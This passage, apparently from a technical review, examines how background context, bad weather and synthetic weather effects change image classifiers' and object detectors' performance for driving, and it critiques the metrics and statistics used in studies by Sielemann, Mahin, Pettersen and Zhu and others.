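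GradCAM and SHAP also rank the networks differently. Sielemann and colleagues state that the ratio falls as networks get larger. The GradCAM figures fit this, but in the SHAP figures the smaller ConvNeXt has a lower ratio than the larger one on all six training sets.

The researchers call the effect of matching backgrounds significant because the margins of error are small, at most 0.007. But those margins only describe variation between images. Each ratio seems to come from a single trained network, and nobody knows how much it would change if the network were retrained from a different starting point.

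Sign shape had a larger effect than surroundings. A sign's outline rules out many classes, but a network can detect the outline only by comparing the sign with what lies behind it. To test whether this makes networks use the background, the researchers trained new networks on signs of a single shape, where the outline doesn't help distinguish classes. With ConvNeXt-Small and medium camera angles, the SHAP ratio rose from 0.583 to 0.657 for triangular signs, from 0.647 to 0.689 for circular signs and from 0.722 to 0.753 for rectangular ones. The ratio also rose for the other two networks. The explanation is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to tell apart instead of 82, which may account for part of the rise.

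For networks trained on all the signs, rectangular signs had the highest ratios and triangular signs the lowest. This order may come from the signs' shapes rather than from how the networks work. A rectangle fills the whole box around it, a circle about 79% and a triangle half, so a map spread evenly over the whole picture could give the same order.

### Accuracy near the ceiling

These are the top-1 accuracies of ConvNeXt-Small, averaged over three training runs:

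| Camera angles | Training backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds | Tested on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Random | 99.83% | 99.87% |
| | Matching | 99.80% | 99.88% |
| Medium | Random | 99.82% | 99.81% |
| | Matching | 99.81% | 99.85% |
| Large | Random | 99.39% | 99.33% |
| | Matching | 99.32% | 99.37% |

The network trained on frontal images with matching backgrounds scored 99.88% when tested on matching backgrounds and 99.80% on random ones. Its error rate therefore rose by two-thirds, from 0.12% to 0.20%. In a test set of 49,200 images, that is about 98 mistakes instead of 59.

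Learned context probably explains only part of this increase. The network trained on random backgrounds could not have learned to associate signs with particular surroundings, yet it also did better on the matching frontal images, by 0.04 points. Those images therefore seem to be slightly easier. A better comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training. For frontal images, training on matching rather than random backgrounds lowered the error rate by 0.01 points on the matching test and raised it by 0.03 on the random one. For large camera angles, it lowered the error rate by 0.04 points on the matching test and raised it by 0.07 on the random one. Camera angle mattered far more. With matching backgrounds in both training and testing, the error rate was 0.12% for frontal images and 0.63% for large angles.

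All these scores are above 99%, so a ceiling effect leaves little room for differences to appear. The face of the sign is enough to identify it in almost every image, so the surroundings can't help or harm much. The surroundings also carry little information in this experiment. Identifying one of 82 equally common classes takes about 6.4 bits, and knowing whether the sign is in a town or the countryside provides at most one bit. The surroundings would probably matter more for a sign that is distant, dirty or half covered by snow. For this reason, Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding rain, snow, fog and more obstructions to future test sets.

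The researchers used a permutation test to check whether training on matching backgrounds helps on matching test images. The test shuffles the results between the two groups many times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. They compared 54 pairs of scores and reported a p-value of 0.0001. The pairs come from three networks, three levels of camera variation, three training runs and two saved versions of each run, one from the 100th pass through the training data and one from whichever pass scored best. Two versions of the same run are not independent, so there are at most 27 independent pairs. The researchers also chose the best version by its score on the test images, which tends to make that score slightly too high.

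The p-value is little help in judging how strong the evidence is. SciPy, the software library the researchers used, makes 9,999 random shuffles by default and adds one to the count, so it cannot return a p-value below 0.0001 at that setting.

The benefit is still probably real. When the three runs are averaged using only the versions from the 100th pass, training on matching backgrounds gives the higher score in all nine combinations of network and camera variation. If each combination were equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance once in 512 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the three networks learned from the same images. The test covers only the benefit on matching backgrounds, not the harm on random ones.

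### When the surroundings change

Sielemann and colleagues conclude that a network's attention to the background, indicated by a low pixel ratio, is not necessarily a fault. The ConvNeXt networks performed slightly better in the surroundings they had trained on, and a network may need the pixels around a sign to recognize its shape. They argue that whether such attention is desirable depends on what the system is for. This corrects their earlier work on the rendering program, which assumed that a higher pixel ratio meant a better explanation.

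The conclusion is well supported as a warning about saliency maps, but it does not show that relying on context is safe. Networks trained on matching backgrounds and tested on random ones had the lowest accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. The drop in accuracy was tiny for these signs, but it can be very large for other objects.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings: urban, highway, rural and off-road. In the training images, two vehicle types appear only in two of the settings, and the other two only in the remaining settings. In the test images, the two pairs of vehicle types swap settings. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way labelled 37.9% of the test images correctly, and only 9.5% in its worst combination of vehicle and setting.

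The vehicle network may have done so much worse than the sign networks because each setting contained fewer classes. Within each setting, a sign network still has to distinguish dozens of signs, so it must learn the sign faces. The vehicle network can narrow the answer to two vehicle types from the setting alone, which leaves only one distinction to learn. Neither study tested this explanation.

Networks trained on real photographs can depend on context too. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, studied a network that labels every pixel in an image. The IoU between the area it labelled as sidewalk and the true sidewalk area was 0.67 in photographs with a car and 0.40 in photographs without one. Scenes without cars may be harder for other reasons, but the network also made sidewalk errors when the researchers erased a car and left the rest of the photograph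 unchanged.

The networks that Sielemann and colleagues trained only had to identify which sign was present. A system that must also detect whether there is a sign could wrongly report one because the picture shows a road. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that "street sign" was among CLIP's most frequent answers for pictures with a road in the background, and *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) also reports that roads mislead vision-language models in this way. Rules about where signs stand also differ between countries, so a sign and background that reliably occur together in Germany may not do so elsewhere.

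### Recognising the object separately

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, propose a method that keeps the context but limits the damage when it misleads. It has four steps:

1. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without a list of classes to search for. It gives each box an objectness score, which is higher for clear and complete objects.
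2. A classifier labels the contents of each box, and separately labels the whole image. Each label comes with a confidence value.
3. The method multiplies each box's objectness score by the classifier's confidence and keeps the box with the highest result.
4. It compares that result with the confidence for the whole image multiplied by the highest objectness score in the image. The label with the larger product becomes the answer.

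Suppose a photograph shows a cheetah in snow, and the detector finds one box with an objectness score of 0.5. The classifier is 80% confident that the box contains a cheetah and 70% confident that the whole image shows a snow leopard. Multiplying each confidence by 0.5 gives 0.40 for the cheetah and 0.35 for the snow leopard, so the method labels the image "cheetah". If the animal were blurred and the confidence for the box fell to 60%, its product would be 0.30, and the method would wrongly label the image "snow leopard".

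The researchers tested the method on several collections of photographs. One contains animals on common and rare backgrounds. ObjectNet shows everyday objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints, ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and Hard ImageNet covers 15 classes with strong links to their surroundings. These are the accuracies of a small ConvNeXt classifier with no extra training:

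| Test set | Whole image | Centre of image | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |

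The combined method did at least as well as the whole image on every set, but much of the improvement comes from zooming in. The researchers left a standard step, cropping each photograph to its centre, out of their whole-image baseline. Cropping this way gives nearly the same accuracy as the combined method on ObjectNet and most of the gain on animals with rare backgrounds. The main exception is ImageNet-A, where finding the object made a large difference. Janouskova and colleagues add that part of the gain on ordinary images may come simply from combining two predictions.

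Cases where removing the background lowered accuracy are clearer evidence that context helps. SigLIP2, a large model trained to match images with text, scored 82.1% on ImageNet with the whole image, 77.2% with the object alone and 82.4% with both. On photographs of fungi, whose species grow in particular habitats, a classifier scored 47.6%, 45.0% and 48.2% in the same three conditions.

The method fails when the detector picks the wrong region. With SigLIP2 on Hard ImageNet, the combined score was 73.1%, slightly below the 74.4% for the whole image. The researchers tested how much depended on the detector by giving it the correct label to search for, which would be impossible in real use. This raised the combined score of a ConvNeXt retrained on cropped objects from 79.2% to 85.5%. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) described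 an earlier version of the method that needed the correct label to find the objects in ImageNet at all.

Stronger classifiers also gain less. With EVA-02, a much larger network, the combined method lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 90.05% to 89.29% and lowered it on all four other test sets with ordinary backgrounds. It still raised accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

The most serious failure for safety involves misleading backgrounds. Spawrious is a set of generated dog images in which each breed has its own backgrounds in training and different ones in testing. A ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on the whole image, 94.3% on the dog alone and 83.0% with the combined method. Adding context to the dog alone lowered the score by 11 points. The method chooses between two answers by confidence, and a classifier that has learned to rely on the background can be confident even when it is wrong.

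### Suppressing the background or using it

The alternative is to train the classifier to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer train a small network on a few hundred hand-marked images to separate objects from their surroundings. They fill the holes left by the objects with an inpainting program, then paste the objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds for training. On the vehicle test with swapped settings, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 95.3%, and accuracy in the worst combination from 9.5% to 87.2%. The method works even if the original training set contains no unusual pairings of object and background, which is useful when such pairings are rare or dangerous to photograph.

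Janouskova and colleagues object that suppression discards information that a classifier needs when the object is unclear. They also dispute calling every frequent pairing of object and background a spurious correlation. The results for fungi support them, and so does Xiao's finding that a network trained on random backgrounds lost about 13 points on ordinary photographs. Roder and Schweighofer's vehicle test can't resolve this disagreement because all its images have swapped settings, so it doesn't measure whether their method reduces accuracy in the usual ones.

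Training can also reduce a classifier's dependence on context without trying to eliminate it. Shetty and colleagues erased single objects from some training photographs and kept the originals in the set. They counted how often a classifier gave a higher score to a photograph with the object erased than to one with a neighbouring object erased instead. The version of their method designed to prevent this error reduced its rate from 34% to 25%, so most of the dependence remained. Mean average precision stayed at 0.60 on ordinary photographs and rose from 0.50 to 0.52 on photographs of objects in unusual situations.

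For road signs, the better approach depends on how often signs are hard to read and how often they appear in unexpected places. Janouskova and colleagues did not test their method on driving images, and the signs that Sielemann and colleagues rendered were too easy to recognize for either approach to show much benefit. Background swapping adds computation only during training, while the combined method runs a detector and classifies several regions for every image, which a moving vehicle would have to do many times a second.

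## Detectors trained in clear daylight and tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness

The experiments so far changed an object's surroundings but mostly not the object itself, whereas bad weather and darkness change how both look. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on photographs of clear days and tested them, without further training, on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night.

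### The training and test photographs

The researchers trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video, and used another 3,563 such images as the clear-weather test. They kept four classes: cars, buses, trucks and people. Three of the detectors, YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, are YOLO models, which predict all their boxes in one pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network used in Vision Transformers. Each detector trained for 100 passes through the data with one fixed random seed, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

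The bad-weather images come from the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool introduced in *ACDC* (2021). They drove around Switzerland with a GoPro camera, recorded one condition at a time, and kept only the stretches where it was intense. They labelled 4,006 images, about 1,000 for each condition. They drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each bad-weather image with a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint.

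Mahin and colleagues tested on 490 fog, 496 snow, 487 night and 1,661 rain images. But ACDC has only 1,000 labelled rain images, and the labels for half of them are not public. The researchers do not explain the difference, so their rain results are less reliable than the others.

### Percentage drop and the Weather Robustness Index

The study reports two measures, both based on mAP50:

drop = max(0, (clear score − bad-weather score) / clear score) × 100%

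Weather Robustness Index = average score over the four bad conditions / clear score

YOLO11m scored 0.6818 in clear weather, 0.6878 in fog, 0.5174 in rain, 0.5157 in snow and 0.3165 at night. Its night score was 53.6% lower than its clear-weather score. Its average over fog, rain, snow and night was 0.5094. Its index, the ratio of that average to its clear-weather score, was 0.747, so it kept about three-quarters of its clear-weather score.

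| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog drop | Rain drop | Snow drop | Night drop | Average mAP50 in bad conditions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.6022 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 0.4373 | 0.726 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.6698 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 0.5010 | 0.748 |
| YOLO11m | 0.6818 | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 0.5094 | 0.747 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5594 | 0.0% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 0.4498 | 0.804 |
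| DETR | 0.2795 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 0.1917 | 0.686 |

Faster R-CNN has the best index, but its average score in bad conditions is 0.4498, lower than YOLO11m's 0.5094. YOLO11m also scored higher in each of the four conditions, so on this evidence it is the better choice for bad weather.

The two formulas also differ when a detector improves. Faster R-CNN scored 7% higher in fog than in clear weather, which the drop formula records as zero but the index counts in full. If the index also ignored gains, Faster R-CNN would score 0.786 and move from "moderately robust" to "moderately weak" on the researchers' scale, which divides the two at 0.80.

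DETR's low index may come from poor training rather than from a weakness of transformers in bad weather. Its clear-weather score was half that of Faster R-CNN, and it scored only 0.39 on cars, while the other detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.83.

### Cars, buses, trucks and people

The average scores hide large differences between classes. These are the drops for YOLO11m, with the number of test objects in brackets:

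| Class | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.8314 | 0.6% (2,134) | 5.8% (7,197) | 0.0% (2,371) | 21.6% (2,000) |
| People | 0.6386 | 10.2% (238) | 23.6% (1,826) | 9.9% (778) | 34.6% (829) |
| Trucks | 0.6343 | 0.0% (401) | 21.3% (553) | 38.1% (173) | 91.0% (22) |
| Buses | 0.6227 | 0.0% (23) | 52.0% (200) | 58.2% (68) | 77.6% (57) |

Mahin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the objects' size and structure and to the contrast in the image. But buses and trucks are larger than cars, so size can't explain why they did worse. The number of training examples may be another explanation, since classes with fewer examples had larger drops. The average drop over the four conditions was 7% for cars (139,549 examples), 20% for people (16,784), 38% for trucks (7,424) and 47% for buses (2,732). Four classes are too few to establish a rule. If the explanation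 is right, though, adding more buses and trucks to the training set could help in bad weather even if every photograph showed a clear day.

The truck and bus figures are also very uncertain. At night, each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks, a recall of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 43%. YOLO11m found 59% of trucks in clear weather, so trucks are probably harder to detect at night, but the size of the difference is unclear. There are so few buses in fog that finding one more would raise recall by more than 4 percentage points.

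mAP50 gives each class equal weight, so 22 trucks affect the score as much as 2,000 cars. Buses and trucks make up less than 3% of the night objects but account for 73% of YOLO11m's fall in score. On cars and people alone, its score would fall by 27% at night instead of 54%, and its index would be 0.876, compared with 0.882 for Faster R-CNN. Most of Faster R-CNN's advantage on the index therefore also comes from buses and trucks.

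### Whether the detectors' confidence is reliable

A driving system may treat a box with 90% confidence differently from one with 30%. Confidence is well calibrated if about 90% of the boxes with 90% confidence are correct. Mahin and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted boxes into groups with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct:

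ECE = sum over groups of (boxes in group / all boxes) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector draws 60 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9 and 40 boxes with an average confidence of 0.3. In the first group, 48 boxes (80%) are correct, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1. In the second, 12 boxes (30%) are correct, so confidence matches accuracy. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the boxes gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

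In the study, the YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.012 and 0.021 in all conditions. For Faster R-CNN, ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to between 0.24 and 0.28 in bad conditions, and for DETR from 0.44 to between 0.53 and 0.58. The researchers conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence remains reliable in bad weather.

That conclusion needs caution, because all three YOLO detectors had a lower calibration error in every bad condition than in clear weather, even at night, when their mAP50 fell by more than half. This may be because the measure depends on which boxes it includes, an ambiguity that *Beyond Classification* (2023) also describes. If the detector in the example also returned 900 false boxes with a confidence of 0.01, its ECE would fall from 0.06 to 0.015, although its useful boxes would be no more reliable. Mahin and colleagues do not report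 the lowest confidence they accepted, but YOLO detectors can use very low limits. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001.

ECE also ignores the objects that a detector misses, since they have no box and therefore no confidence value. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists this among the known faults of common calibration scores. On BDD100K, Taylor and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which a YOLO detector missed no more than about 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to restore the 20% limit produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

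### Weather mixed with place and camera

The clear photographs come from American roads (BDD100K) and the others from Swiss roads (ACDC), with different cameras and labelling. These differences may also contribute to the drops, which Mahin and colleagues attribute to the change in environment alone. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) separates several causes of distribution shift in detection, including changes in the appearance of images, the mix of classes, the layout of scenes and how people draw the labels. All of these differ between BDD100K and ACDC.

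Some of the differences could greatly affect the scores for buses. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows an ACDC night scene in which a Faster R-CNN labels a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999. The detectors in Mahin's study had no train class, so they could not have labelled a train correctly, and every train they labelled as a bus would have lowered their score for buses. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

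The way ACDC was labelled may also make it harder. When annotators could not identify something in an image, they checked the matching clear photograph and the surrounding video. The test can therefore include objects that are almost invisible in the image the detector receives. This is useful for measuring danger on the road, but it makes the scores less comparable with those from datasets labelled differently.

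### Clear photographs of the same roads

ACDC's clear photographs could separate much of the effect of weather from the effect of place and camera. In an extended version of the dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues labelled 1,503 of them and made the labels for 1,003 public. A researcher could test a BDD100K detector on these images and split the share of its score that it keeps into two parts:

night score / BDD100K clear score = (ACDC clear score / BDD100K clear score) × (night score / ACDC clear score)

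The first part measures the change of place, camera and labelling, and the second mostly measures darkness. For example, if YOLO11m scored 0.50 on ACDC's clear images (an invented figure), the drop to its night score of 0.3165 would be 37%, not 54%. Mahin and colleagues did not run this test.

Sakaridis and colleagues report scores that allow a similar comparison for two other detectors, a Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a one-stage design. Both trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime photographs from German cities. These are their mAP50 scores on ACDC, as percentages, over eight classes:

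| ACDC images | Faster R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| Fog | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| Rain | 23.9 | 22.6 |
| Snow | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| Night | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Night is again the worst condition, with drops of about 45%, so darkness lowers scores even when the country and the camera model stay the same. The other results differ from Mahin's. Both detectors scored higher in snow than in clear weather, and fog lowered their scores by 24% and 16%. Averaged over the four conditions, they kept about 84% and 83% of their clear-weather scores, more than any detector in Mahin's study.

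The class scores differ even more. Across all the bad conditions, this Faster R-CNN scored 19.6 on buses and 20.0 on trucks, compared with 19.4 and 16.4 on ACDC's clear images. FCOS lost about a fifth of its score on buses and very little on trucks. Both detectors therefore scored poorly on buses and trucks in ACDC whatever the weather, which suggests that the change of dataset accounts for a good part of the large drops in Mahin's study. Scores fell most, by 48% to 62% from clear images, for bicycles, motorcycles, and cyclists and other riders, classes that Mahin and colleagues left out.

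A change of place and camera alone also has a sizeable effect on detection scores. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on ACDC's clear images instead of Cityscapes, its score on clear ACDC images rose by 5.0 points. Training on ACDC's bad-weather images raised the score in bad weather by 6.9 points.

ACDC's paired images do not match exactly, however. The traffic had changed by the time the researchers drove a route again, and the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. The clear score in the table also combines all the routes, so snow may score higher because the snowy routes had easier traffic. A stricter test would compare each condition only with its own paired clear images. *CATS-V2V* (2025) has recordings from ten locations in varied weather and light, which could be used for another real-world comparison.

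Li and colleagues added artificial weather to photographs from KITTI, a German driving dataset, so the traffic was identical in every condition. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With fog at half strength and the darkest light setting, YOLO11s fell from 0.782 to 0.643, Faster R-CNN from 0.734 to 0.663 and RT-DETR-L, a transformer-based detector, from 0.699 to 0.667. RT-DETR-L kept the largest share of its score, so the poor result for DETR in Mahin's study does not apply to transformers in general. But RT-DETR-L also started with the lowest score, and it reached a required F1 of 0.65 in only 489 of 4,201 combinations of weather and light, compared with 3,007 for YOLO11s.

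### Why fog appears almost harmless

In Mahin's study, three of the five detectors scored at least as well in fog as in clear weather. This is again partly because every class counts equally in the score. YOLO11m did better on the 23 buses and 401 trucks in fog than on those in the clear test, which cancelled out a loss on people. If only cars and people were counted, its score would drop by 4.8% in fog.

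The foggy scenes also seem easier. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a large detector on ACDC's clear and night images. On a stricter average-precision score, it reached 46.2% in fog and only 32.0% in clear weather, although its ACDC training images included no fog. Looking for the cause, the researchers found that objects in the clear images were much smaller on average and that the fog images contained far fewer objects of the difficult types. Mahin's fog set fits this description, with 238 people compared with 778 in the similarly sized snow set.

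Fog may remove the hardest objects from the test because it hides distant vehicles first. In Li's simulated fog at half strength, about 74% of the light from a vehicle 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 22% from one 50 metres away. ACDC leaves an area unlabelled if people still can't identify it after checking the video and the clear photograph. A distant car that neither people nor the detector can see would then not count as a miss, leaving larger and nearer objects in the test. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies has checked it.

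Other evidence shows that fog does cause harm. Taylor and colleagues used DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single confidence threshold meant to limit misses to 20%, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, found that simulated fog brightens street photographs and reduces their contrast. In their example, a network that labels every pixel did worse as the fog on the same street thickened. The near-zero drop in Mahin's study therefore does not mean that a detector trained on clear days is safe to use in fog.

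### Adding bad weather to the training set

ACDC also provides some evidence on whether more varied training images help. Sakaridis and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, which detects and outlines each object, on images from either one bad condition or all four. Training on all four raised its score from 15.6% to 24.4% in fog, from 20.8% to 27.4% in snow and from 10.7% to 14.2% at night, but only from 21.3% to 21.6% in rain. The mixed training set was four times as large, so the extra images may partly or wholly explain these gains.

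Shapiro and colleagues trained their detector on ACDC's clear images, each time adding about 400 images of one other condition (fog, rain, snow or night), and tested it on all the conditions. For rain, snow and night, adding images of the same condition worked best. At night, the detector scored 24.5% after training with night images and between 21.5% and 21.8% after training with daytime images of fog, rain or snow. In fog, however, it scored about 51% after training with rain or snow images, compared with 44.6% after training with fog images. ACDC's validation set has only 100 fog images, so that exception may be partly chance.

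## Adding artificial weather until a detector fails

Adding artificial weather to a single photograph leaves the place, traffic and camera unchanged, so researchers can thicken the fog in small steps and record the step at which a detector fails.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the lens. The standard model adds the two effects together at each pixel:

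I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's brightness in the clear photograph and I is its brightness in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself. The distance d is measured in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. Together, d and β determine t, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

Density is easier to picture as visibility, the distance at which t falls to 0.05. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) gives this distance as 2.996/β, so a visibility of 100 metres means a β of about 0.03 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, t is exp(−0.03 × 50), or about 0.22, so the object keeps about 22% of its contrast. If a dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the road behind it 0.5 and the fog 0.8, then in the foggy image the car has a brightness of 0.67 and the road 0.73.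 The difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07.

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), by the researchers who later built ACDC, used this equation to add fog to clear street photographs. The edited images kept their original labels, so nobody had to label pictures taken in fog.

The equation needs a distance for every pixel, which another network usually estimates. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) show a method that placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave the sky far too clear. The simple version of the equation also assumes the fog is equally dense everywhere. According to *SynFog* (2024), it leaves out light that the scene reflects into the fog, and a realistic simulation must also include lamps and the camera's lens and sensor.

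### Drawing the other conditions

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested detectors with simpler effects from Automold, a free software library. Its author, Ujjwal Saxena, has explained an early version of the code:

| Condition | How the code draws it | What the effect leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Lightens and blurs random patches, more densely near the centre of the picture | The distance to each object |
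| Rain | Draws 1,500 short grey lines, then blurs and dims the whole picture | Drops on the lens and reflections on wet roads |
| Snow | Makes dark pixels two and a half times lighter | Falling flakes and snow lying on objects |
| Brightness and darkness | Multiplies the lightness of every pixel by the same factor | Street lamps, headlights and camera noise |
| Shadow | Halves the lightness inside random polygons | Any object that could cast the shadow |

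Saxena's explanation does not cover sun flare. The library draws it as a bright disc with a trail of fainter circles, without modelling how strong light affects a real lens and sensor.

Some of these shortcuts produce images that real weather could not. The early snow code changes only pixels with a lightness below 140 on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel at 130 becomes pure white while one at 150 doesn't change, so a grey road can end up brighter than a pale wall.

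### The first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu start by running a detector on a clear photograph and recording the class and box of the object it recognises best. They then add one kind of weather at strengths of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and so on up to 100%. The first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the detector gives a different class, or a box that no longer overlaps enough with the original one. If a detector finds a car at every fog strength up to 40% and loses it at 42.5%, its coefficient for that photograph is 0.425. The detector's score for fog is the average over all the photographs:

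average first failure coefficient = (FFC₁ + FFC₂ + … + FFCₙ) / n

The search tests weather strengths in order without skipping any, because a detector might fail at one strength and recover at a higher one. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether a detector that fails will keep failing as the weather gets worse.

The coefficient measures consistency, because it compares each answer with the detector's own answer on the clear photograph, not with the true label. A detector that mistakes a van for a bus in the clear photograph, and keeps doing so in thick fog, gets a perfect score.

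The test used 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. These are the average coefficients as percentages, so higher figures mean that a detector withstood stronger effects:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
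| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightness | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkness | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN did best in every condition, while the two YOLO models performed too similarly to rank using 100 photographs. After discussing brightness and then darkness, the paper calls the other three detectors strongly robust, but its figures support this only for darkness. When the images became brighter, those three first failed at average strengths of 16.5% to 25%.

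Faster R-CNN's perfect score for brightness is odd. Its answer never changed on any of the 100 photographs, even at full strength, although the other detectors failed early on the same images. Brightness accounts for more than a third of Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv11s. Without it, Faster R-CNN would average 67.2% and YOLOv11s 46.5%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that keeping only the best-recognised object may have caused errors, and they show a photograph in which Faster R-CNN drew several boxes around one car.

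The ranking is also weak evidence for comparing network designs. Detectron2 is a software library that includes versions of Faster R-CNN, so the best and worst results may come from closely related networks.

These failures were hard to predict from the detectors' confidence. Under shadow and brightening, average confidence hardly changed over most of the range, even though three of the four detectors had early first failures. With snow, the confidence of all four dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% strength and then partly recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the snow effect, since it happened to every detector at once. Real snowfall doesn't begin with such a jump, so the low snow scores may partly reflect a fault in the simulation.

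### Why 70% fog is not a safety limit

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous above 70% fog, the average strength at which it first fails. Thinner fog is not necessarily safe, because the detector fails on many photographs below that average. The standard deviation is about 18 percentage points, so if the failure points followed a bell curve, the detector would have failed on about one photograph in six by 52% fog, and on about 2% of them by 33%. A safety limit would have to be based on the failure rate that a driving system can tolerate, which would probably put it well below the average.

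The percentage also has no physical unit. A developer can use the fog equation to convert a setting into visibility. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, β is 0.06 times the strength, so half strength means a visibility of about 100 metres and full strength about 50. Automold's fog patches have no such conversion. Rain has the same problem, although *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) tied its artificial rain to millimetres of rainfall per hour. Pettersen and Zhu say their settings need this kind of calibration before anyone can use the thresholds in practice.

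Following only one object per photograph hides other failures. If a photograph shows a nearby car and a distant pedestrian, the detector could miss the pedestrian at 10% fog without affecting the coefficient, as long as it still found the car.

A detector might also pass in moderate fog and in dim light but fail when the two occur together, which separate coefficients for fog and darkness can't show. Li and colleagues therefore test mixtures of conditions, and count a setting as safe only if the detector reaches a required F1 score over all the vehicles in a set of scenes. Nine strengths each of fog, low light and rain make 729 mixtures. To avoid testing them all, they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts scores at untested settings from nearby tested ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After each test, the program picks the setting whose result should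 settle the most doubtful cases.

Across all three-way mixtures of weather, this method needed an average of 69 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of the safe settings and at most 5% of the unsafe ones. In each of the other two runs, it missed one unsafe setting, out of six in one run and thirteen in the other, so it can overlook a small region of failure.

The limits did not transfer between detectors. When Li and colleagues used one detector's limits to predict another's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used a detector's own limits. Limits also varied between scenes. For a new view on a road they had already tested, the researchers correctly predicted 78% of outcomes from a clear photograph and 82% after four tests on that view. They say it is still unknown whether such limits hold in natural weather on a new route.

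### Why digital darkness looks harmless

All four detectors withstood digital darkening up to an average strength of at least 88%, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that they can work effectively at night. Results on real photographs contradict this conclusion, since the best detector that Mahin and colleagues tested lost more than half of its score on them.

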